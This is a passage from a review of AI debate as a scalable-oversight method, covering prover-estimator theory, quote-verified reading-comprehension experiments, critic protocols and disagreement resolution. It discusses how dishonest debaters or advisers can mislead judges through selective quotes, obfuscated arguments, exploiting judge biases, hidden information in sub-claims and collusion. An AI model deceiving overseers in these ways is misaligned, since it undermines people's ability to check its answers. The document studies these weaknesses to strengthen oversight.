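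These guarantees cover only average scores over many questions, so the score in a single debate doesn't reliably show who was right. They also assume that the estimator can adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed, which game theory calls a Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per split, so real debates would need far fewer sub-claims per split than the ninety or hundred used above.

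The prover and the estimator must also have similar abilities. When a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator could not defend against.

### The cost in human queries

Prover-estimator debate limits what the debaters have to compute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the debate and the original input together, that a judge can inspect and still decide a question correctly when the honest side plays perfectly.

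Their method treats a computation as a network of simple logical operations, called gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The opponent names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate, then checks its output against its two inputs. Naming one gate among *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the check takes three more. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits instead of a million outputs.

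Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. With an input of a million bits, any question whose answer depends on every bit needs at least 20 queries, so the figure they give for problems of any complexity, around 20, is closer to a minimum. By their formula, checking a computation with a trillion gates takes up to 43 queries, which is still very few.

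The saving depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. In the 100-step argument, an opponent with that power would name the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models would show the same pattern. Their model also treats each query as a single bit with a definite value, which is much simpler than judging whether a clinical trial was sound.

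The earlier protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* works with limited debaters and avoids obfuscation, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. This would be easy for the 100-step argument but would take too long for one that branches into billions of steps.

### A simpler protocol for stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probability estimates with random checks. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Her opponent, Bob, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those statements. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches a question for the judge.

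In the drug example, Alice says that 60 of the 90 trials support the drug. If the majority claim is false, at least 15 of those 60 statements are false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. Sixteen repetitions reduce Alice's chance of avoiding detection to about 1 per cent. If she had claimed 46 supporting trials out of 90, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would win by pointing this out.

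The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is the same as fractional block sensitivity, an existing concept from the theory of computation. In a debate with *d* splits, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. He does not need to know which sub-claims are false, or even how likely each one is. The new protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. It works on every individual question instead of on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

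Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. For the 100-step argument, their formula implies that a checker who wants to be right 95 per cent of the time must ask the judge about at least 90 steps. They call the protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each individual argument, not just the hardest ones. To handle delicate arguments with fewer questions to the judge, researchers would have to assume more about how human judgement works.

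Bob hardly argues in this protocol, so he may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater altogether. They object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. If a conclusion would still hold with a small share of wrong answers, a judge can question one untrusted system and spot-check its claims. The number of checks grows in inverse proportion to the share of errors the conclusion can tolerate. However, the method requires the full computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds.

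### How well this defends a judge

These formats leave little room for rhetoric. The estimator contributes only numbers, and the judge answers one narrow question without hearing either side argue. In the footbridge debate, Debater A could not have won by talking about competent engineers. But the prover writes the sub-claims, so it can still choose their wording.

Misleading arguments are harder to keep out. Suppose A splits "the bridge is safe" into forty claims, one per bolt, with the rule that the bridge is safe if most bolts are sound. Thirty-eight are sound, and 18 of them would have to crack to overturn the majority, so this argument is even more stable than the one about drug trials. A can report the condition of every bolt truthfully, but the rule is wrong because the two cracked bolts hold the main span. The proofs assume that the rule is correct, and Li and colleagues require a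 rule that people can easily verify. A judge who thinks counting bolts is a reasonable test would approve this one.

The proofs also treat the judge's final answer as the truth. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always rated negatively worded claims as improbable. The prover could word its sub-claims to exploit this bias. The estimator would then have to either predict the judge's biased answers, which would make its own probabilities inconsistent, or give accurate probabilities, which the judge would contradict. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, because a biased judge could reach the wrong answer even after examining every branch of the argument.

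Random errors by the judge would also cause problems if Li and colleagues' protocol were applied literally. With a ρ of 4 and three splits, Bob may catch a false answer in only one debate out of 64, so it takes about 290 debates to be 99 per cent sure of catching it. If the judge randomly got one question in a hundred wrong, an honest Alice would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of those debates.

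A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues combines debate with assurance that training explores enough possible behaviour, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Together these are meant to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues partly solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, but only for stable arguments. Both need good human input as much as any other form of debate does. *Avoiding Obfuscation* says that the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill", and mentions that debaters could hide information in their choice of sub-claims.

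### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate and describe their work as the first complete test of the protocol. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and drew claims from reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They replaced the human judge with larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, and took a majority vote over several checks. They trained the estimator on the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts, and updated it five times as often as the prover because the theory assumes that the estimator adapts to the prover.

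Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. In the run with the smallest models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could read the passage. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days and produced no better results.

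Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not produce behaviour that models can learn through ordinary training. They call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence for that is weak because every model was small, the debates were shallow, the judge was noisy, and nothing in the training directly rewarded sensible sub-claims. They acknowledge that the results do not refute the protocol. The experiment provides even less evidence about manipulation, because it included no deliberately obfuscated arguments and the prover never became good enough to exploit anyone. It also relied on the judging models to label intermediate sub-claims, whereas in the theory the judge labels only the last one.

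Guan and Hou recommend starting with simpler pieces. They would first check that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then train the estimator on a fixed set of sensible sub-claims, and only then let the two debaters learn together. They would test resistance to obfuscation last.

Irving wrote in 2025 that UK AISI hoped to see more experiments with people, along with datasets designed to contain obfuscated arguments. He thought most earlier studies had been too small to detect the problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and aiming for very reliable correct answers. She argued that studies aiming only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow ones.

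## Verified quotes in debates about short stories

In OpenAI's physics debates, the judge had only the statements of two human debaters to go on. Later experimenters, many of them at New York University, used questions about short stories, which let debaters support their claims with passages copied from the text. The judge either cannot read the story or has only a few minutes with it, but can be sure that the quoted passages appear in it.

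The questions come from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions. Most of its texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who had read a whole story wrote the questions. Others tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look through the text. The later debate experiments use questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. Each question has four possible answers, but the debaters argue over only two, the correct one and a wrong one that readers found tempting.

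Fiction suits these experiments because the judge cannot work out the answer from general knowledge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges started 91 per cent of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

### What the software checks

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a simple program to check quotes. A debater puts tags around any words it claims to be quoting. The program removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quote and the story, then looks for an exact match. The judge sees the quote marked as verified if there is a match and unverified if there isn't. Untagged words reach the judge unmarked, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes.

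Michael and colleagues built a similar system for human debaters. The judge sees verbatim quotes in yellow, and a side panel lists them in the order they occur in the story, so the judge can tell which events came first and where the gaps are.

A match proves only that the words appear in the source. The judge can't learn from it who is speaking, whether the speaker is sincere or what the next sentence says. If the report on the footbridge says that the inspector "refused to approve reopening", a debater could quote "approve reopening" and pass the check. Khan and colleagues' program also ignores punctuation, so a debater could present a question from the story as a statement and the quote would still match.

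The judge also has to pay attention to the marks for them to work. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes even after being told not to trust them.

### Early experiments: the quotes helped but the arguments did not

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and chose one to three short passages to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, correct or not.

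The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages that both writers had chosen, and some saw the story, the passages and the writers' arguments. Clicking on a passage took judges to its place in the story, so they could check the quote and its context.

Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. Workers who said in a follow-up survey that they had read the passages were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no such difference, and a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted them.

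One possible explanation was that nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading argument, because the writers had worked independently. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument, with its own supporting passages. The researchers also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges after a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement.

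This time every judge had the passages, and only the arguments varied. Without arguments, judges were correct 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were correct 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. When the payment rules made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 75 per cent sure, the error rates were almost the same, at 13.7 per cent without arguments and 13.3 per cent with them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

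The baseline in these experiments was demanding, although the results are often summarised as a failure of debate. The passages came from two writers who each wanted to win, so a judge who saw only the passages was already reading a kind of debate with the prose removed. The experiments found that the prose added nothing, but they did not test whether judges would do better with two debaters than with one adviser. The judges could also look at the story, and may have learned more from skimming it than from the writers.

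### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed most of these conditions at once. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story, could question the debaters after every round and decided when to end the debate. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. Together, the two debaters could therefore reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story in a round.

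The judge's score depended on the probability they gave to the correct answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. Without the deduction, a judge could have kept asking for quotes until most of the story was on the screen. A consultant had twice as much space for text and quotes as each debater.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of the human debates and 74 per cent of the human consultancies. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and remained so after an adjustment for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy months after debates had begun, and the participants changed over that time.

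Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did. They quoted an average of 402 characters per round, against 362 for the two debaters together, and by the end had revealed 5.8 per cent of the story, compared with 3.5 per cent in debates. Judges in consultancies therefore saw more verified text but were less accurate. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater has a reason to provide that evidence.

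The team also tested GPT-4, then a leading model, as both debater and consultant. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies, not a reliable difference. GPT-4 made poor use of quotes. Its debaters filled about a quarter of the space allowed for them, and 35 per cent of what they quoted repeated earlier material, compared with 3 per cent in human debates. It was also bad at defending false answers. Judges were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent).

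### A genuine quote that misleads

One of the stories, *The Cool War*, shows how an opponent can deal with selective quotation. Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm while planning to kidnap an American colonel and take his place. The question is why Pashkov sold the Cubans ammunition. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

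The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov's own words to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This seems to settle the matter, but Pashkov is talking to the people he intends to frame. The honest debater quoted a later scene in which two arrested Cubans complain of being "framed by a fat little Russian". Both sides' quotes had passed the check. After this first exchange, the judge assigned a 70 per cent probability to the wrong answer.

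The judge noticed that the dishonest debater's quotes came from two places in the same conversation, and asked for everything in between. The dishonest debater replied with other lines from the scene. The honest debater objected that these quotes proved only that Pashkov had sold the arms. It then quoted a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat, like the Russian the Cubans had blamed. The judge leaned slightly towards the correct answer and asked again for the missing text.

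The dishonest debater then quoted part of the missing text, in which Pashkov sits down at the Cubans' table and slips an invoice into his pocket. In the same round, the honest debater pointed out that this conversation took place before the arrests. The honest debater also quoted a later sentence in which Pashkov leaves the invoice on the front seat of a stolen car, and another in which a guard reports the discovery. Together, these passages explain the arrests. The judge's final probability for the correct answer was 99 per cent.

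Another judge considered the same question with a single consultant, who defended the wrong answer and relied on the same line about disturbances. This judge also read about the invoice disappearing into Pashkov's pocket, but nobody mentioned the stolen car. One of the consultant's quotes began a line or two after the sentence in which Pashkov plants the invoice.

The judge tried to find the missing evidence by asking the consultant what somebody defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned the arrests but left out the Cubans' claim that a Russian had framed them. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but neither helped. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60 per cent confidence, but remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

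Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand, so they show how an opponent can expose a misleading quote but not how often this happens. Exposing one requires an opponent who knows the story well. When GPT-4 debated the question against itself, both sides quoted the line about disturbances in support of opposite answers and kept repeating it.

### Debaters chosen for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues made model debaters more persuasive and tested whether this helped or misled the judge. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, in which a second model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The debates had three rounds, with arguments of up to 150 words. In consultancy, the single adviser had up to 300 words per argument, so the judge had about the same amount to read in both formats.

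In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. In a separate test, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debate, 54 per cent with consultancy and 48 per cent with no help. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent.

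Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection. They rated each debater by how often it won, without using the correct answers. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. Selection had helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped the dishonest consultants more.

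This result is useful evidence about judge hacking because the selection process rewarded only persuasion. If the easiest way to persuade the judge had been a trick unrelated to the truth, accuracy should have fallen. But selection applied only mild pressure compared with training. It chose among arguments that the model already tended to write, and going from 16 drafts to 32 brought no further gain. The models had also been through RLHF, which tends to make them reluctant to lie or bad at it, and debaters assigned the wrong answer sometimes conceded. A model without that reluctance might have benefited more from selection when arguing for the wrong answer.

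Quotes may explain part of the improvement. The selecting model saw each draft after the checking program had marked its quotes, so it could favour drafts whose quotes had passed. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, while weaker debaters invented more quotes. Persuasion and evidence therefore increased together, and their effects cannot be separated in the tournament results.

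### What the quotes contributed

The closest thing to a direct test is a smaller experiment in the same paper, in which Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies where speakers could use only quotes, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone. Adding arguments to the quotes made it less accurate, since this let dishonest speakers explain the evidence away. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because speakers defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The team still allowed both in its main experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

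This agrees with the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, in which people did best when they saw passages without arguments. The two experiments used different judges and different rules about access to the story, which makes the agreement more convincing. Human judges also seem to know that the quotes hold the useful information. Of the 16 who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotes.

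Neither experiment isolates the effect of the software check, because taking away the quotes removes both the story's own words and the assurance that they are genuine. Measuring the value of that assurance would require showing judges the same quotes with and without the marks, which none of these studies did. Judges in the one-turn study could look up every passage in the story, so its result concerns well-chosen extracts and has little to do with verification. Speakers could use verified quotes in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, and in all the human experiments of Khan and colleagues that included a debate or a consultancy. The advantage of debate over consultancy in those experiments comes from having an opponent when both formats already had verified quotes.

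The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues compared quotes plus arguments with quotes alone, and found that adding the arguments didn't help. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, compared two debaters with one adviser, and found that adding the second debater did help. Both findings can be true if the opponent helps mainly by choosing different quotes. In *The Cool War*, for instance, a judge who saw only the two sides' quotes in story order would have had most of what they needed.

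Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly and labelled the causes, allowing more than one per debate. The most common cause, found in 67 per cent of these debates, was that the honest debater had picked poor quotes, often overlooking one that clearly proved the point. In 26 per cent, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes at all. The tone of a whole story may convey a character's motive, for instance, without any sentence stating it. A judge who believed only verified quotes would favour whichever answer had a quote to support it.

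None of these studies tested different limits on how much debaters could quote. Michael and colleagues chose 250 characters after informal pilots, in which debaters did not always use a longer allowance and struggled to make a coherent case with a shorter one. A limit stops debaters from overwhelming the judge with text, but it also restricts how much context they can give. In the *Cool War* debate, the dishonest debater gave the limit as a reason for not quoting the whole passage the judge had asked for.

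### Whether more rounds help

In most of the measurements, longer debates did not make judges more accurate, even though an opponent needs at least one further turn to answer a misleading quote. In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges were correct 72.8 per cent of the time after the first arguments and 72.2 per cent after the counter-arguments. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their model judges were most accurate after only one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same as the debate went on, while that of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly. Letting human judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy either.

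The model debaters may have run out of good material. Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters often repeated quotes from earlier rounds when they should have introduced new ones, and suspected that better quotes would stop accuracy from falling in longer debates. The skilled human debaters in the experiments of Michael and colleagues seldom repeated themselves, and stopping early seemed to hurt accuracy in their debates. In 25 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round. The *Cool War* judge favoured the wrong answer after one round, and would have been among them by stopping then. But this figure covers only the mistakes, so it doesn't show how many judges stopped after one round and were right.

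*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went beyond selecting persuasive arguments and trained a model to win debates. Judges of these debates were as accurate after one turn as after two. The paper's comparison with what it calls double consultancy helps to explain why. In double consultancy, two consultants argue for opposite answers without responding to each other, and the judge reads both.

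On easy questions, judges were right 73.5 per cent of the time with a single consultant, 82.2 per cent with two consultants and 82.5 per cent with a debate. Nearly all of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant came from hearing a case for each answer rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. On hard questions the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent. Debate's advantage was again nine points, but the replies may account for nearly four of them. Rebuttal seems to matter more when the first presentation of the evidence leaves real doubt.

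### How far the results carry

The language models in these experiments are now far behind the leading systems, so the accuracy figures for AI debaters and AI judges are mainly of historical interest. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' recent persuasion experiments, for example, were far more skilful talkers than GPT-4. A stronger debater should be better at finding the decisive quote when it is right, but also at building a false case from genuine quotes when it is wrong. Which ability grows faster is an empirical question, and the favourable trend Khan and colleagues measured covers only a narrow range of models from 2023.

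Work from 2026 has examined more carefully where debate's benefit comes from. *When does debate help a weak judge* linked debate's earlier successes to evidence the judge was missing, and the hidden-story design is a clear case of this. Guan and Hou's debaters also argued about long passages, but they learned too little for the experiment to test whether access to a text protects the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies using a weak judge's verdicts as rewards for a stronger model, where any weakness in how the judge reads evidence would affect what the model learns.

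Khan and colleagues expected their results to hold only where debaters can produce evidence that the judge can trust. Without it, they wrote, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. They had also tried debates on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, with GPT-4 as the debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as the judge. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the debates did not make the judge more accurate than it was on its own.

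## Debates with no source text to check

Many questions people would want to ask an advanced AI system have no source text that settles them. No document contains the answer to a new programming problem, while a contested question about public health has thousands of documents, some of them wrong. The judge can still follow a step of reasoning, try a program on a small input, or compare the sources each side cites. These checks protect the judge only if it can carry them out and does so.

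### When the judge already has all the facts

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debates with and without a source text, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read, and software checked the debaters' quotes. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. All four models are now obsolete.

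Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but it did not always beat the judge answering alone. On questions with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all of them did better still when they could read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no reliable difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that debate did not help more partly because the judges had been trained to answer questions and not to assess arguments.

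In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When an opponent automatically took the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, overall accuracy was about the same either way. However, accepting a wrong answer may do more harm in training than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that the first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

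### Objections that a judge can test

That study used harder problems and newer models. Its tasks came from programming competitions and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers could check every answer automatically, but the judge had to reach its verdict by reading.

One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and explained why. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had a proposer but no critic.

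A good objection can be much easier to check than the whole solution. Suppose a program is meant to find the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the critic writes that the program returns 5 instead of 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. The judge can trace the program on those three numbers without knowing how to write a better one. Such an example can partly substitute for a verified quote, because the judge can check the claim instead of trusting the critic.

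The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also recorded how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked something out themselves instead of summarising what they had read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) | Judges who checked: no critic → critic |
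|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. Where the critic helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

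The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so a gap in solving ability was not enough to produce a benefit. In the three pairings with a benefit, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were almost equally good at this. The judges in those two pairings also checked less once a critic was present and tended to report its disagreement as if it were testimony. Since both problems occurred in the same two pairings, the study cannot show which mattered more. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

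This partly explains the weak results of 2024. Kenton and colleagues asked their judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and found that this either made no difference or made results worse. They guessed that weak judges were replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own. The judges that benefited in 2026 were probably strong enough for their own checks to be useful.

In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. If they had been good at catching the critic's mistakes as well as the proposer's, they should have scored higher. They seem to have adopted the critic's judgement, including its errors. This did little harm because the critics were honest and rarely invented faults; they mostly erred by failing to object to wrong solutions. A critic trained to win would have reason to invent objections, and nobody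 has tested how these judges would handle them.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed 1 to 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairings and did not measurably change the scores. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap. The benefit seems to have depended on one specific objection that the judge could test, with little gained from further argument.

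### Advisers who settle the dispute themselves

If a judge cannot decide between two expert arguments, the experts might be able to narrow the dispute for it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a protocol based on human mediation. Two AI advisers who disagree try to find the right answer together, and either may change its mind. It works as follows:

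1. Each adviser answers the question independently and explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise, step or smaller question that their disagreement depends on.
3. Each considers the evidence on the crux and revises its confidence in the two answers.
4. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, then writes a new argument.
5. If they now agree, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 2, for up to five turns.
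6. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict.

In the footbridge example, one adviser says the bridge is safe because thirty-eight of its forty bolts are sound, and the other says it is unsafe because two have cracked. They accept the same facts, so the crux is whether safety depends on how many bolts are sound or on which ones. A judge with no training in engineering could understand that question, and the first adviser might concede without the judge's help that it depends on which ones.

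Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions from three very difficult collections on science and other specialist subjects. They kept only questions on which the two advisers disagreed and one was right. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two small models that answered about 20 per cent of the questions correctly on their own.

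Averaged over all the conditions, the judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with disagreement resolution, 57.0 per cent with double consultancy (two independent arguments) and 49.2 per cent with debate. The debate figure is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, and the advantage largely remained when the team balanced the questions so that each adviser started out right about half the time.

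The gain averaged 21.3 points with GLM and Kimi as advisers, but only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest collection, judges did much better after reading independent arguments from GPT-4o and Claude than after either kind of exchange. With stronger judges, debate was slightly better than disagreement resolution.

The judges contributed very little to these results. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, faced an unresolved dispute only 12 times in the team's analysis of its verdicts. The idea that a judge can verify a simplified crux is therefore almost untested. Accuracy depended on which answer the advisers settled on, and in roughly a third of cases they settled on the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. A judge that always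 chose the better adviser's original answer would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, but it would need to know which adviser was better.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate for sufficiently weak judges if the advisers are well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Let β be the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence in the correct answer and the outcome, which is 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it does not. When an adviser's choice goes against the outcome its confidence predicts, the difference is at least one half, or one quarter when squared, so the proof limits each adviser's chance of being wrong to 4β. Both are then right at least 1 − 8β of the time. A judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time, so this guarantees an advantage only if β is below 1/16, or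 about 0.063.

The lowest β the team measured for any type of move was 0.068, and β was around 0.5 for moves that ended on a wrong answer. The proof therefore does not explain the experimental results. Part of the difficulty is that the team recorded confidence only as low, medium or high, scored as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the measured β could not fall below 1/16.

### If one adviser does not cooperate

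The protocol assumes that both advisers follow instructions and reason in good faith. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but did not test this. Disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable, because an honest adviser may give in, whereas an honest debater keeps objecting to the end. If the adviser gives in, the judge hears two advisers supporting the wrong answer.

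A dishonest adviser would need to fool only the other adviser, not the judge. It could refuse to change its answer, agree to discuss a crux that favours its side, and wait. The team's counts of each adviser's moves suggest that this would often work, since advisers gave up right answers even to partners that were not trying to deceive them. When GPT-4o held the right answer and its partner disagreed, it gave up that answer in about 86 per cent of turns. Claude did so in about 44 per cent, GLM in 59 per cent and Kimi in 27 per cent.

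If an honest adviser held firm, the judge would still face an unresolved dispute, as in debate. The judge might be better off if the exchange exposed a simple crux, but a dishonest adviser could steer the discussion away from it, much as OpenAI's dishonest debaters steered free-text debates. Jiang and colleagues list agreement traps as a risk and call for safeguards against collusion. One option would be to require an adviser that changes its answer to name the specific claim that persuaded it, so that the judge could check it before accepting the agreement.

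### Citations that the judge cannot open

Debaters can cite documents on questions about the world, but there is no single document that everyone trusts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Experts had already labelled the claims true or false by checking them against scientific articles.

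The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge rated a claim as true or false and gave a confidence level, discussed it with AI advisers over three rounds, and then answered again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

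The advisers could cite web pages from a pool the researchers had assembled for each claim. Some pages supported the truth and others contained misinformation. Judges saw the citations but did not have access to the pages. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to expand the search engine's short extracts and give the advisers more to cite, so some of the "source" text was written by an AI system. Under one version of the instructions, model judges had to treat evidence as verified if it came with a web address. This is a much weaker check than matching a quote against a text, because misleading pages also have web addresses.

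Debate still improved judges' accuracy, which rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a consultancy. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy (71.1 against 55.9 per cent). Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate (69.0 against 64.3 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. The test for a difference between the two groups was not significant either, so the study does not establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

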